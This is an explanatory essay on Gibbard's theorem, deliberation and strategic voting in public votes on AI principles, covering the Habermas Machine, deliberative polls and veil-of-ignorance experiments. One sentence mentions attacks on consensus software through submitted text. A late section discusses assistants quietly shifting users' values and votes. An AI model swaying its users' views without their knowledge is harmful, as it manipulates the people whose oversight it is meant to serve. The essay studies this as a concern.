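Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, argue that discussion can create conditions that let a group avoid the problems identified by Arrow's and Gibbard's theorems. People who talk a question through may come to see it as a choice along one line, which gives them single-peaked preferences. They may also discover an option that nobody had listed, such as an assistant that remembers only what a user asks it to. Anyone who misstates her views in front of others risks being caught and losing their trust. The political theorist David Miller (1992) had already argued that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked, and that deliberative democracy is therefore less vulnerable to strategic voting.

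This doesn't require people to agree on what to do. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a group discussing energy. Its members may realise that they are trading cost against the environment. They learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and natural gas is in between. If everyone then has single-peaked preferences along that line, no one can gain by misreporting them under the median rule.

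### Speeches as moves in the game

But people can also speak strategically. Suppose the nine friends choosing a restaurant (four for burgers, three for Thai food and two for Ethiopian) hold a practice vote before the real one. If everyone is honest, the two Ethiopian fans see that their favourite is last and switch to Thai, which wins. But one burger fan could raise his hand for Ethiopian in the practice vote. Each option then gets three votes, so the Ethiopian fans see no need to give up their favourite. In the real vote he goes back to burgers, which win with four votes.

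A discussion followed by a vote is a game form under Gibbard's definitions, because a player's action can be a plan for what to say in the discussion and how to vote after hearing the others. The theorem therefore applies to it under the usual conditions.

The theorem assumes that a participant's own preferences stay the same, but it assumes nothing about why the others act as they do. A participant with settled views may therefore have no strategy that is best whatever the others do, even if the discussion changes everyone else's mind. If the others are easy to persuade, she may even have more to gain by misleading them.

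List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, describes a theorem of his own about this. He treats deliberation as a function that turns everyone's rankings before the discussion into everyone's rankings after it, and asks for five things:

- The function accepts any rankings.
- Everyone comes out with a coherent ranking.
- If all agree beforehand, they still agree afterwards.
- Nobody's later ranking always ignores her earlier one.
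- People's later views on any two options depend only on the group's earlier views on those two.

With three or more options, the only function that satisfies all five requirements is the one in which nobody ever changes her mind. The last requirement is meant to stop a participant from shifting the group's opinion of A and B by misstating what she thinks of C. List thinks this requirement is probably too strict, since people reasonably learn about two options from what others say about a third. He concludes that a realistic discussion may be open to misrepresentation, and that how much this matters depends on the participants' motives.

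### Evidence that only one person has

Gibbard's theorem concerns preferences, but voters also have different information, which can make voting honestly a mistake even when there are only two options. Suppose a jury of twelve can convict only by unanimous vote. Each juror has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, and all the jurors want to convict only if guilt is more than 99% certain. One juror's clue points to innocence. Her vote matters only if the other eleven vote to convict. If they vote according to their clues, the odds of guilt in that case are about 4,800 to 1, even counting her own clue, so she should vote to convict. If every juror reasons this way, the clues pointing to innocence have no effect on the verdict.

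Discussion solves this problem when the jurors all have the same goal. They can pool their clues, reach the same conclusion and vote accordingly, and none of them gains by misleading the others.

The incentive to lie returns when people have conflicting goals. List recounts an example by David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen about three jurors, which is easy to adapt to an AI system. In the adapted version, three reviewers must all agree before an assistant may advise on drug doses, and each has tested it privately. Two are cautious and want to allow the advice only if all three tests went well. The third wants to allow it if at least one did. His own test went badly. His report can affect the decision only if both of the other tests went well, and in that case he wants to allow the advice, so he reports a success. The cautious reviewers can work this out, so they have no reason to believe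 him.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen found that honest discussion is sometimes possible under majority rule if people are unsure of one another's goals, but that a unanimity requirement still gives them reasons to lie. *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) shows that once jurors can talk before voting, a wide range of voting rules leads to the same equilibrium outcomes. (In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own plan.) One reason is that if everyone expects the rest to vote as the discussion suggested, no single vote can change the result under any rule that requires more than one vote but less than unanimity. The two findings are compatible because Austen-Smith and Feddersen study when complete honesty can survive, while Gerardi and Yariv compare all the outcomes that strategic talkers might reach, including by lying. A developer that replaces a majority rule with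 a two-thirds rule may therefore change very little if participants talk beforehand.

Other models suggest that honesty can easily break down in a public input process. According to *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007), honest equilibria exist only if people of every type are optimistic that most of the group shares their preferences. A platform such as Polis, which aims to show participants where they stand, would let people in a minority see that most of the group doesn't share theirs. Odora's *Deliberation and Voting* studies two-candidate elections in which voters share some interests but not others, and proves that honest communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule once the electorate is large enough. The result doesn't show that a thousand people are too many, but it suggests that even if deliberation leads jurors to be honest, it may not have the same effect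 in a public vote.

These models mostly assume that nobody can check what participants say. If people can show evidence, such as a transcript of an assistant giving a dangerous answer, honest discussion becomes easier, and List cites work suggesting that this could hold even under unanimity. Participants who lie then risk being caught, but the risk is much smaller for statements about values, because nobody can verify how much a participant cares about free speech.

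### What happened in deliberative polls

List and colleagues used nine deliberative polls to test whether discussion makes preferences single-peaked. In such a poll, randomly sampled members of the public answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, spend a weekend discussing it with one another and with experts, and then answer the same questions again. The polls covered 13 issues, and participants ranked three to five options on each.

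For each issue, the researchers looked for the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and recorded the share it fitted. When there are few options, this share is high even without discussion. Any line through three options fits four of the six possible rankings, so two thirds of participants would fit if the rankings were evenly spread. With four options the figure is one third, and with five it is about 13%.

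| Issue | Options | Share fitting one line before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing property-tax revenue, New Haven | 4 | 51.5% | 80.3% |
| Electricity policies, Texas (the HL&P poll) | 4 | 52.1% | 67.7% |
| Goals for electricity, Texas (the WTU poll) | 5 | 24.3% | 33.0% |
| Airport expansion, New Haven | 3 | 77.3% | 81.1% |
| Head of state, Australia | 3 | 82.8% | 77.6% |
| Future of the monarchy, Britain | 3 | 65.1% | 64.7% |

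Across all 13 issues, the average share rose from about 51% to 61%. It rose by 14 percentage points on issues that had received little public attention, by 12 on moderately familiar ones, and not at all on the three most prominent. The discussion seems to have caused much of the change. In New Haven, half the participants discussed taxes first and half discussed the airport first, and each half's shift on taxes came largely or entirely around its discussion of them. Where the polls tested knowledge, the share also rose more among participants who knew more at the end, by 15 points on average against 5 for the rest.

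The chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same first choice fell by nearly five points on average, so the group did not move towards agreement. This supports the idea that people can come to share a view of the question while disagreeing about the answer.

The evidence on strategic voting, however, is less encouraging than the averages suggest. List and colleagues were mainly interested in majority cycles, which become rarer as more people's preferences fit one line, but the median rule is strategyproof only if everyone's preferences fit. A voter whose preferences fit the line can safely be honest whatever the others want, while a voter whose preferences don't fit may gain by misreporting. After a weekend of discussion, the preferences of about four in ten participants still didn't fit.

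Organisers also have to know which line to use. In eight of the 13 cases, the best-fitting line changed during the poll, so organisers could not have fixed it in advance. If they worked it out from the final rankings, participants could influence the choice of line by misreporting their own.

The polls also took people's answers at face value, so they measured how stated preferences changed, not whether discussion made people more honest. The effect would probably vary across AI principles, because many people already have firm views on free speech and political bias, while few have argued about whether an assistant should remember its users.

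### Software that writes group statements

A weekend of moderated discussion is expensive, and some researchers now use language models to do part of the work. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues introduced the best-known system, the Habermas Machine, in 2024. Its name refers to the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the steps:

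1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
4. The members rank several drafts chosen in this way, and the voting rule picks one.
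5. They criticise the winner in writing, the system drafts revised statements, and they vote again.
6. They choose between the original winner and the revised one.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) adds that each simulated election has 16 drafts and that the members then rank four winners. The simulated elections and the members' vote both use the Schulze method, under which a draft wins if it beats every other draft in a head-to-head majority vote. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, measuring each chain by its weakest victory.

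Since the members' vote has more than two possible results and no dictator, Gibbard's theorem for ranked ballots applies to it, provided that chance doesn't break ties. Suppose five people rank three statements:

| Member | Honest ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | X, Y, Z |
| 2 | X, Z, Y |
| 3 | Y, X, Z |
| 4 | Y, X, Z |
| 5 | Z, Y, X |

Y beats both X and Z by three votes to two, so it wins. Now suppose Member 1 moves Y to the bottom of her ranking, making it X, Z, Y. Z then beats Y three to two, Y still beats X three to two, and X beats Z four to one. The chain from X through Z to Y is as strong as Y's direct victory over X, so X and Y tie. If the tie is broken alphabetically, Member 1 gets X, her favourite. If it is broken by a coin toss, she has a one-in-two chance of getting X and otherwise gets Y, which would have won anyway.

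Members can also misreport in the simulated election, because the opinion a member writes serves as her ballot. An earlier version of the system added up predicted strengths of preference, a method that Tessler and colleagues warn may reward people who greatly overstate their likes or dislikes. Rankings limit this, since nobody can put a draft lower than last. But a member can still write an opinion meant to change the ranking the model predicts for her, and researchers have tested attacks on consensus software through submitted text.

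In the trials, groups of up to five people endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and ended up less divided than they began. The machine at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but gave minorities extra weight after the round of criticism. If members knew this, some might exaggerate their objections.

Participants in the trials had little reason to misreport their views, because the winning statement committed nobody to a policy. Some may still have wanted it to sound more like their own opinion. The trials are therefore weak evidence about how people would behave if the wording became a rule, though they are good evidence that the software can find wording people like.

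Members communicate only with the machine, not with one another. Tessler and colleagues think this may make members more willing to share their true feelings, but it also removes one of the supposed safeguards against misreporting, because no other member can challenge a false claim or remember who made it.

Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the model's predictions of their rankings so that they can correct mistakes. This would help honest participants whose rankings the model predicted wrongly, but it would also let dishonest ones check what the model had predicted from the opinions they gave.

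### A formal test for common ground

Chooi and colleagues raise a different objection to the Schulze method, that it follows majorities. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insulting statement wins.

They propose a test that gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. Let μ(S) be the probability that a statement from the model belongs to the set S. A coalition T, out of n voters, can block a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to it, and

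μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε,

where ε is a margin of tolerance. With no margin, 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives. The lower the margin at which nobody can block a statement, the better it represents common ground.

Their procedure for finding such a statement samples some statements, then repeatedly picks a voter at random and removes her least favourite until one statement remains. In tests with 100 simulated voters on abortion, a related veto rule chose statements that needed an average margin of 0.0008, compared with 0.011 for the Schulze method and 0.087 for plurality. Letting a language model write the common-ground statement was less reliable. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, its statements on abortion needed margins of 0.11 to 0.28, depending on what information the model had about the voters.

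The simulated voters all answered in character, so these tests can't show what strategic people would do. A case where lying helps a voter is easy to find. Suppose two people use the procedure to choose among X, Y and Z. Participant 1 ranks them X, Y, Z, and Participant 2 ranks them Y, X, Z. Participant 1 is drawn first to remove an option. If she honestly removes Z, the next draw decides between X and Y, and each has an even chance. If she removes Y instead, X is certain to win, because both participants prefer it to Z.

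### Summaries that reward exaggeration

In a large discussion nobody can read everything, so participants rely on summaries. Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2025), in *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes*, suggest that some summaries give people a reason to propose things more extreme than they want. The problem arises when a summary shows several typical positions, chosen to minimise the squared distances between participants and the nearest position shown, as k-means clustering tries to do. If the organisers instead show the median on a single scale, and preferences are single-peaked, participants gain nothing by exaggerating.

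In their example, 27 people discuss the temperature of a room. Nine want 11 to 19°C, nine want 21 to 29°C and nine want 31 to 39°C, with one person at each whole degree. A summary with three positions shows 15, 25 and 35°C. Now the person who wants 32°C claims to want 55°C. The summary has to place one position near this outlier or accept a very large squared distance. The best solution gives the outlier a position of its own and divides everyone else between the other two:

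| What the person who wants 32°C reports | Positions shown |
| --- | --- |
| 32°C | 15, 25 and 35°C |
| 54°C | 15, 25.6 and 38.25°C |
| 55°C | 17.86, 32.75 and 55°C |

The middle position is now almost exactly what he wants, but the lie only just works. With a report of 55°C, the squared distances add up to 495.96 for the positions shown and 496.28 for the best arrangement in which the outlier shares a position with other people. At 54°C, the second total is smaller. He doesn't need to know the threshold, though, because any higher number also works, so exaggerating more is safer.

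He gains only if the others move towards what looks like the middle ground. Behrens and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it on people. They suggest minimising plain distances instead of squared ones, which would give 15, 25 and 36°C after the same lie and so wouldn't help him. They also suggest showing how many people support each position. Participants would then see that 14 people support the lowest, 12 the middle and one the highest, although nobody knows how much attention they would pay to the numbers.

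Organisers already use similar displays to discuss AI. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a roundtable in December 2024 where vTaiwan, a public consultation project, used Polis to map opinions on AI regulation and tracked how they shifted. Polis uses k-means, but participants can only agree, disagree or pass, so nobody can submit the equivalent of 55°C. They can still vote in unusual combinations, which affect the map less directly. Behrens and colleagues suspect that human moderators and language models may also give a lone extreme view too much space when trying to cover the full range of opinion.

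### Which of the theorem's conditions discussion can change

Discussion can best get around the theorem by narrowing the range of preferences that people hold. The deliberative polls suggest that it often does this on unfamiliar questions, but not completely. Organisers would still need a rule, such as choosing the median, that uses the shared line on which people place the options.

Deliberation can also change the number of possible results. A group may narrow the choice to two options, and a majority vote between them is then strategyproof. But if the discussion determines which two remain, people have a reason to speak strategically during it. Discussion may instead produce a new option, such as adding "only when the user asks" to a yes-or-no vote on memory. The vote then has three possible results, so Gibbard's theorem applies. The new option may still be worth adding, since everyone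 might prefer it.

If people settle their views before the procedure starts, Gibbard's theorem applies to the new views, but preferences that change during the procedure are harder to fit into his framework. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to reflect on a policy with a chatbot, reflect alone or watch an unrelated video before discussing the policy in groups of three. Chatbot users tended to change their opinions while reflecting, whereas the others changed theirs during the discussion. The chatbot also improved the quality of the discussion by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video. An AI model scored quality, rewarding well-justified and respectful arguments, but a participant can make such an argument without giving her real reason.

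Deliberation doesn't change who has the final say, so a developer that may adopt any text it likes remains a dictator. It also doesn't stop one person from taking part under several names. Software can introduce chance, for example by sampling different drafts each time, but Gibbard's later theorems show that chance helps little. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, recommend keeping language models away from formal decisions and using them to support discussion. That would keep the software out of the vote count, though its summaries could still influence how people vote.

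The social penalty for lying works differently, because the theorem covers only how people rank the outcomes. Fear of being caught can keep people honest only if others know who said what and can check it. Organisers could attach names to speeches and keep ballots secret to protect voters from pressure, but then nobody could tell whether a participant had voted the way she spoke.

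## Voting on norms that will govern the voters

People who will live under a rule can ask whether it is right and whether it suits them, and the answers may differ. Gibbard's theorem applies whichever question guides their votes, because it does not depend on why voters prefer one outcome to another. Gibbard described a game form as "a game without utilities attached to outcomes", and the players' preferences can come from self-interest, conscience or habit.

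The idea of the self-interested voter is part of a wider view in which politics seeks the best compromise between private interests that are given in advance and can't be reconciled. *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) associates this view with social choice theory, but Gibbard's proof doesn't depend on it. Anyone who reads the result of a vote as a record of the public's values, however, must assume something about voters' motives, and that assumption is doubtful when voters have something to gain.

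### Judgment and interest

A class of 21 students is choosing how a tutoring assistant should treat graded work. The assistant could give no help, only hints, or full help, including writing the answers.

One of the students thinks "hints only" is the right rule, because students would learn from the hints and grades would still mean something. She ranks hints first, no help second and full help last when she judges by what is right. But she is short of time, so full help would suit her best, then hints, then no help.

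If the student votes for full help, she hasn't necessarily misreported her preferences. Vlek points out that manipulation in Gibbard's sense is meaningful only if we also know the voter's honest preferences. The student's preferences are what she wants after weighing everything. A vote for full help is accurate if she wants it despite her doubts, but if she cares more about the class having the right rule, the accurate vote is for hints.

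Either ranking can also give her a reason to vote strategically. Suppose the class uses plurality voting and the stricter rule wins ties:

| Her ranking | How the other 20 vote | If she votes for her favourite | If she votes for her second choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By judgment: hints, no help, full help | 9 no help, 1 hints, 10 full help | Full help wins (her last choice) | No help wins |
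| By interest: full help, hints, no help | 9 no help, 9 hints, 2 full help | No help wins (her last choice) | Hints win |

A conscientious voter can face the same dilemma as a selfish one. A vote for hints may come from a student who thinks hints are right or from one who wants full help but is settling for less.

The wording of the question affects which ballots count as sincere. If the teacher asks "Which rule do you want?", the student can sincerely answer by judgment or by interest. If the teacher asks "Which rule would be best for the class?", only her judgment is a sincere answer, although nobody could tell if she answered by interest instead. *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting*, a philosophy dissertation, rejects six ways of reading votes as preferences and favours reading them as statements about the common interest. It leaves open whether people ought to vote that way. If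 they don't, organisers who read the votes as statements about the common interest will misunderstand them.

Even when someone votes for the common good, we can't tell their motive from the vote. *No Man is an Island* (2011) discusses evidence that economic conditions affect elections, which some researchers took as a sign that voters are selfish and others as a sign that they are altruistic. The article notes that people may support the public interest to further their own indirectly, since they are members of the public too.

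Mixed motives can distort a result even when nobody votes strategically. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) recounts an example by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, whose numbers can be applied to a class of 100 students choosing between hints and full help. Full help would benefit 40 students, and hints would benefit the other 60. In both groups, 80% believe hints are right. The 40 vote for full help out of self-interest. The other 60 vote by conscience, so 48 choose hints and 12 choose full help. Full help wins by 52 votes to 48, although it benefits only 40 students and only 20 think it right.

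A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, so none of these students could have gained by misreporting their preferences. The teacher would still be wrong to conclude that most of the class approves of full help, or that most would benefit from it. She could ask about approval and benefit separately. But if the answers about approval decide the rule, students who want full help have a reason to say they approve of it, and if those answers decide nothing, students have little reason to think hard about them.

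### Choosing a rule before knowing whom it will help

People's self-interest and their judgment are more likely to agree when they can't tell whom a rule will favour. A student who doesn't know whether she will be short of time next year has a selfish reason to consider both possibilities. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock applied this idea to constitutions in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A constitutional rule governs many future decisions, and people who can't predict which side they will be on have a reason to accept a rule that treats both sides tolerably. The philosopher John Rawls proposed an extreme version, the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their own place in it.

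In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the veil on principles for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant earned money by harvesting trees in a group with an AI assistant and three other players, who were really computer programs. The four players had fields of different quality. The participant chose one of two principles for the assistant: help the most disadvantaged players, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields. Some participants, picked at random, learned which field they had before choosing. The others chose behind the veil and found out afterwards.

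| Study | People recruited | Effect of the veil on the odds of choosing to help the worst-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Described game | 239 | 9.3 times higher |
| 2. The same, with more people | 890 | 2.6 times higher |
| 3. Game played in real time | 891 | 2.2 times higher |
| 4. Participants knew the other players were programs | 253 | 4.5 times higher |
| 5. Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect |

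If half of the informed participants chose to help the worst-off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did too. The estimates from the small studies are very imprecise. In study 1, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. The result of study 5 suggests that wording matters, because the veil had no clear effect when participants saw what each principle would do in a chart but had no description in words.

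After the game, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some people who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had benefited from it, would now lose by it. Among them, in study 2, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among participants who had chosen the other principle and would now lose by it, only 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to it, compared with 33% of the rest.

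Participants behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choices. In study 1, these mentions accounted for about 51% of the variation in what people behind the veil chose, while attitudes to risk accounted for less than 7%. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness and not just about insuring themselves against bad luck. That may be right, but participants gave their reasons after choosing, and may have cited fairness because it sounded better than caution.

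These experiments are evidence about what people want, not about how they vote. Each participant chose alone between two principles for her group, so she had no opportunity to vote strategically. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by staying loyal to a principle.

Weidinger and colleagues suggest offering more principles, such as a hybrid that guarantees the worst-off a minimum and otherwise maximises the total. If a group voted on three principles, Gibbard's theorem would apply even behind the veil, because ignorance of one's position doesn't make everyone agree. Rawls expected people to protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise the total. Suppose the three principles would produce these harvests:

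| Principle | Worst-off player | Average player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help the worst-off | 6 trees | 8 trees |
| Hybrid | 5 trees | 10 trees |
| Collect as many as possible | 2 trees | 12 trees |

Someone who reasons like Rawls ranks the options from top to bottom, and someone who reasons like Harsanyi ranks them in reverse. If nobody ranks the hybrid last, preferences are single-peaked and the group can safely adopt the median choice. So the veil may help by simplifying the disagreement, although the experiments didn't test this.

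Real users know who they are when they vote on an assistant's principles, including whether they are disabled or devout and whether they have an essay due. Buchanan and Tullock's argument depends only on ordinary uncertainty about the future, but it works best for rules that last. AI constitutions have so far changed quickly. Anthropic replaced its list of principles in January 2026, and OpenAI has revised its Model Spec repeatedly. If a rule may last only a year, most people can guess whether it will help them.

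### Voting on the voting rule

A public that governs an AI system may also have to decide how it will vote, including how many supporters a principle needs to pass. Voters then have a reason to judge each voting rule by which principles would pass under it.

Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, devised a test based on this idea. Voters rank the options, then rank the available voting rules according to which option each rule would pick. A rule passes if it picks itself when applied to the rankings of rules.

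Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, show how the Borda count can fail. Suppose three people rank five drafts of a constitution:

| Participant | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 3 | e, b, c, d, a |

Under the Borda count, b wins with 9 points and a comes second with 8. The group then votes on whether to keep the Borda count or let Participant 1 decide everything. Participant 1 would choose a, which Participants 1 and 2 both prefer to b, so both vote to make Participant 1 a dictator. With only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the dictatorship wins.

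Koray proved that this problem is general. The result covers rules that treat all options alike and always pick an option that everyone ranks first. Such a rule passes the test for all possible rankings and against all possible rivals if and only if it is strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting, and satisfies Arrow's independence condition. With three or more options, only dictatorial rules meet both conditions.

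The test is severe because a rule has to beat even absurd rivals. Koray and Slinko show that some non-dictatorial rules pass if society first excludes inefficient rules, which sometimes pick an option when everyone prefers another. This wouldn't save the Borda count in the example, because dictatorship is efficient and would remain a rival. The dictator never prefers another option to the one chosen. Voters may also care about the rule itself. Participant 2 might refuse to live under a dictator even to get draft a, and Koray and Slinko accept that some people have such ethical objections.

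Participant 2 also has a selfish reason to refuse, because a dictator who agrees with her about this draft may disagree with her about the next one. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) study voters who must also plan for future votes. Each voter knows how likely she is to favour a future change, but not what the change will be. She wants the voting rule most likely to produce the result she will prefer. A rule that requires s votes for any change is "self-stable" if no other threshold could get the s votes needed to replace it.

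If all voters are equally likely to favour change, they all like majority rule best, even if they expect to oppose nearly every proposal. Whatever the split turns out to be, each voter is more likely to be in the larger group than in the smaller one, so each wants the larger group to win. Uncertainty therefore leads selfish people to agree on a fair rule, as Buchanan and Tullock hoped.

The agreement can break down once voters know that they differ. Barberà and Jackson describe ten voters, of whom six are almost certain to favour any change and four are almost certain to oppose it. The first group would most like a change to require four votes, and the second group would most like it to require eight. Under majority rule, which requires six votes, the first group can lower the requirement to four. The second group then has enough votes to raise it to eight, where it stays. For some groups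 of voters, no requirement is stable.

Barberà and Jackson consider only rules that count everyone's vote equally. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, drops that restriction and gets a bleaker result. Suppose five people decide by majority, and each is equally likely to be for or against any proposal. Each gets her way 68.75% of the time. If three of them took all the votes, each of the three would get her way 75% of the time. Those three are a majority, so they can vote to exclude the other two, who would then get their way only half the time.

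Gafni proves that in this setting, if indifferent voters might vote either way, dictatorship is the only voting rule safe from replacement. Other assumptions give less restrictive results, and almost any reasonable rule is stable if voters hold suitable beliefs about the future. Voters who look further ahead may also keep a rule because they fear what would follow its replacement. Still, a developer that lets the public amend its own voting rule would be wise to exempt equal voting from amendment.

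### Amendment thresholds

Many constitutions make it harder to change the voting rule than to pass an ordinary measure. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule is always self-stable if changing it takes a unanimous vote. But a single objector among a thousand participants could then block every change to the rule. Requiring two thirds is more practical but doesn't guarantee stability. In another of their examples, 11 of 16 voters want to lower the requirement below a majority, which is just over the two thirds needed to change it.

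A high threshold offers little protection if a smaller group can change it. California used to require two thirds of voters to approve taxes and bonds for schools, but a simple majority could amend that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of voters approved Proposition 39, which lowered it to 55%. Talmon and Shapiro (2021) point out that if a majority can amend the rule, three fifths of the voters can lower a two-thirds requirement to three fifths and then pass their proposal.

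This trick doesn't work when the same threshold applies to both votes. As Barberà and Jackson point out, a group with enough votes to lower the threshold already has enough to pass the measure it wants.

*In the Beginning there were n Agents* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2020) proposes a voting threshold that governs its own amendment. Lowering it takes as many votes as the current threshold requires, and raising it takes as many as the new threshold would require. Under this rule, Proposition 39 would have needed two thirds of the vote. Shapiro and Talmon build the rule into their protocol for constitutional governance and give an example with five members and a current threshold of one half. Two members want to keep it, two want two thirds and one wants three quarters. The threshold rises to three fifths, because three of the five want it at least that high. It can't rise to two thirds,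 because that would take four members.

Abramowitz and colleagues assume that members have single-peaked preferences over thresholds. They deliberately don't derive these preferences from the measures that a threshold would let through. But a voter with a particular measure in mind may not have single-peaked preferences.

Suppose nine students sit on a committee that sets the tutoring assistant's rules, and five votes are enough to pass anything. One member likes high thresholds because they protect minorities, and in general she would like to require eight votes. But she also wants the assistant to give hints only. Six members, including her, support that rule, and the committee will vote on it after settling the threshold. The table shows how much she values each threshold, on a scale of her own:

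| Votes required | Value of the protection | Value of the hints rule | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 5 (it passes) | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 (it passes) | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 (it fails) | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 (it fails) | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 (it fails) | 3 |

If someone proposes raising the threshold from five to seven, she will vote against it, even though she generally thinks seven is better than five. She wants the proposal to fail, so she hasn't misreported her preferences. But anyone who took her vote as an opinion about thresholds in general would wrongly conclude that she favors simple majorities.

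Her preferences have two peaks, at six and at eight. If the committee uses the self-amending rule and asks each member to name a threshold, her best answer depends on what the others say:

| What the other eight ask for | Result if she asks for 6 | Result if she asks for 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six ask for 7, two ask for 5 | 6 (her first choice) | 7 (her fourth) |
| Seven ask for 8, one asks for 5 | 7 (her fourth) | 8 (her second) |

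No number is best for her in both cases, so she has no dominant strategy.

The committee could vote on the hints rule first, but she would face the same conflict over the next measure she wanted. It could also delay any new threshold by several years. Members would then find it harder to guess which measures the threshold would block. This would restore some of the uncertainty that Buchanan and Tullock relied on.

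Gafni doubts that a protected amendment rule achieves much. Ordinary votes can decide budgets, appointments and emergencies, and a group that controls these decisions may be able to leave the protected rule with no practical effect. In a public input process, for example, a bare majority might appoint the moderators who decide which amendments reach the ballot.

### When the assistant influences its voters

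If the class adopts full help, its members will spend the next year talking to an assistant that follows that rule, which may change how they see graded work before they vote again. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, warns that a model's values may alter its users' values and actions without their realising it. He expects this influence to grow as people use AI agents that act for them around the clock.

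Of the two models in Anthropic's 2023 experiment, only the one trained on the public's principles would discuss whether the moon landing was faked. Someone who relied on that model for a year would have learned different things from someone who relied on the other, so a constitution could affect what users believe.

Gibbard's theorem takes each player's preferences as fixed, but a single vote can still meet that condition. A student's ranking on the day she votes can reflect what she expects the assistant to do to her. She may oppose full help because she expects that it would make her lazy and that she would stop minding. The theorem applies to her ranking as it does to any other.

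The condition fails when several votes form one procedure and the result of an early vote changes what people want in a later one. The student may then have one ranking this year and another next year, and the theorem doesn't specify which one to use. One can apply the theorem to each vote separately, or treat her later self as another player whose behaviour she has to predict.

That prediction can affect her vote now. Suppose 12 of 21 students prefer hints and 9 prefer full help. Someone proposes trying full help for a year and then holding a majority vote on whether to keep it. One of the 12 is curious and would most like to try full help and then return to hints. Her second choice is to use hints throughout, and her last is to have full help for good. The other 20 students are evenly split on the trial, so her vote decides it.

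| Effect of the trial year | Vote after the trial | How she should vote on the trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody changes their mind | Hints return, 12 to 9 | For |
| Two of the 12 come to prefer full help | Full help stays, 11 to 10 | Against |

Each vote has only two options, but the votes together have three possible results. To vote well now, she has to judge how much the assistant will change her classmates' minds, and perhaps her own.

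The amount of persuasion needed depends on the margin. Two converts are enough here, but if 18 students had preferred hints, it would have taken eight. In a vote of 1,002 people split 551 to 451, it would take 51 converts, or about 5% of the voters. A small influence on each user could therefore reverse a close decision if it pushed people in the same direction, which not all influence does. In the experiment by Li, Qian and colleagues, people changed their opinions while reflecting on a policy with a chatbot, but not necessarily towards the chatbot's own principles.

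Ordinary legislation has the same features. A school curriculum shapes future voters, a smoking ban changes what people will tolerate in a restaurant, and legislators write the election laws under which they run for reelection. Few people think this makes such votes illegitimate. If an AI constitution were objectionable because earlier decisions partly shaped its voters' preferences, all lasting self-government would be objectionable for the same reason. Gibbard's theorem also applies to a legislature in the same way as to a public vote on an AI system.

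This reply seems right about the theorem, but the influence may still differ in degree. People can see a smoking ban and argue about it, whereas an assistant's influence is spread over private conversations, and Frazier notes that users may not know which model another product uses. Voters might also ask the assistant to explain the next ballot, including proposals to change its own principles. But people can switch assistants more easily than move to another country. That helps only if the assistants differ, and Frazier lists the diversity of values between models among the questions that need answers.

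He also suggests that searching for one correct set of values may be a mistake. Models could instead represent a range of reasonable positions and let users steer between them, while the public decides which positions to exclude. This would remove some reasons for strategic voting. If each student chose her own assistant's setting and nobody else's choice affected her, she could pick the one she preferred. But if the teacher grades on a curve, a classmate who gets full help can lower her grade. She then cares about everyone's settings, and the class still has to vote on which ones to allow.

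## Experiments on strategic voting by people and AI agents

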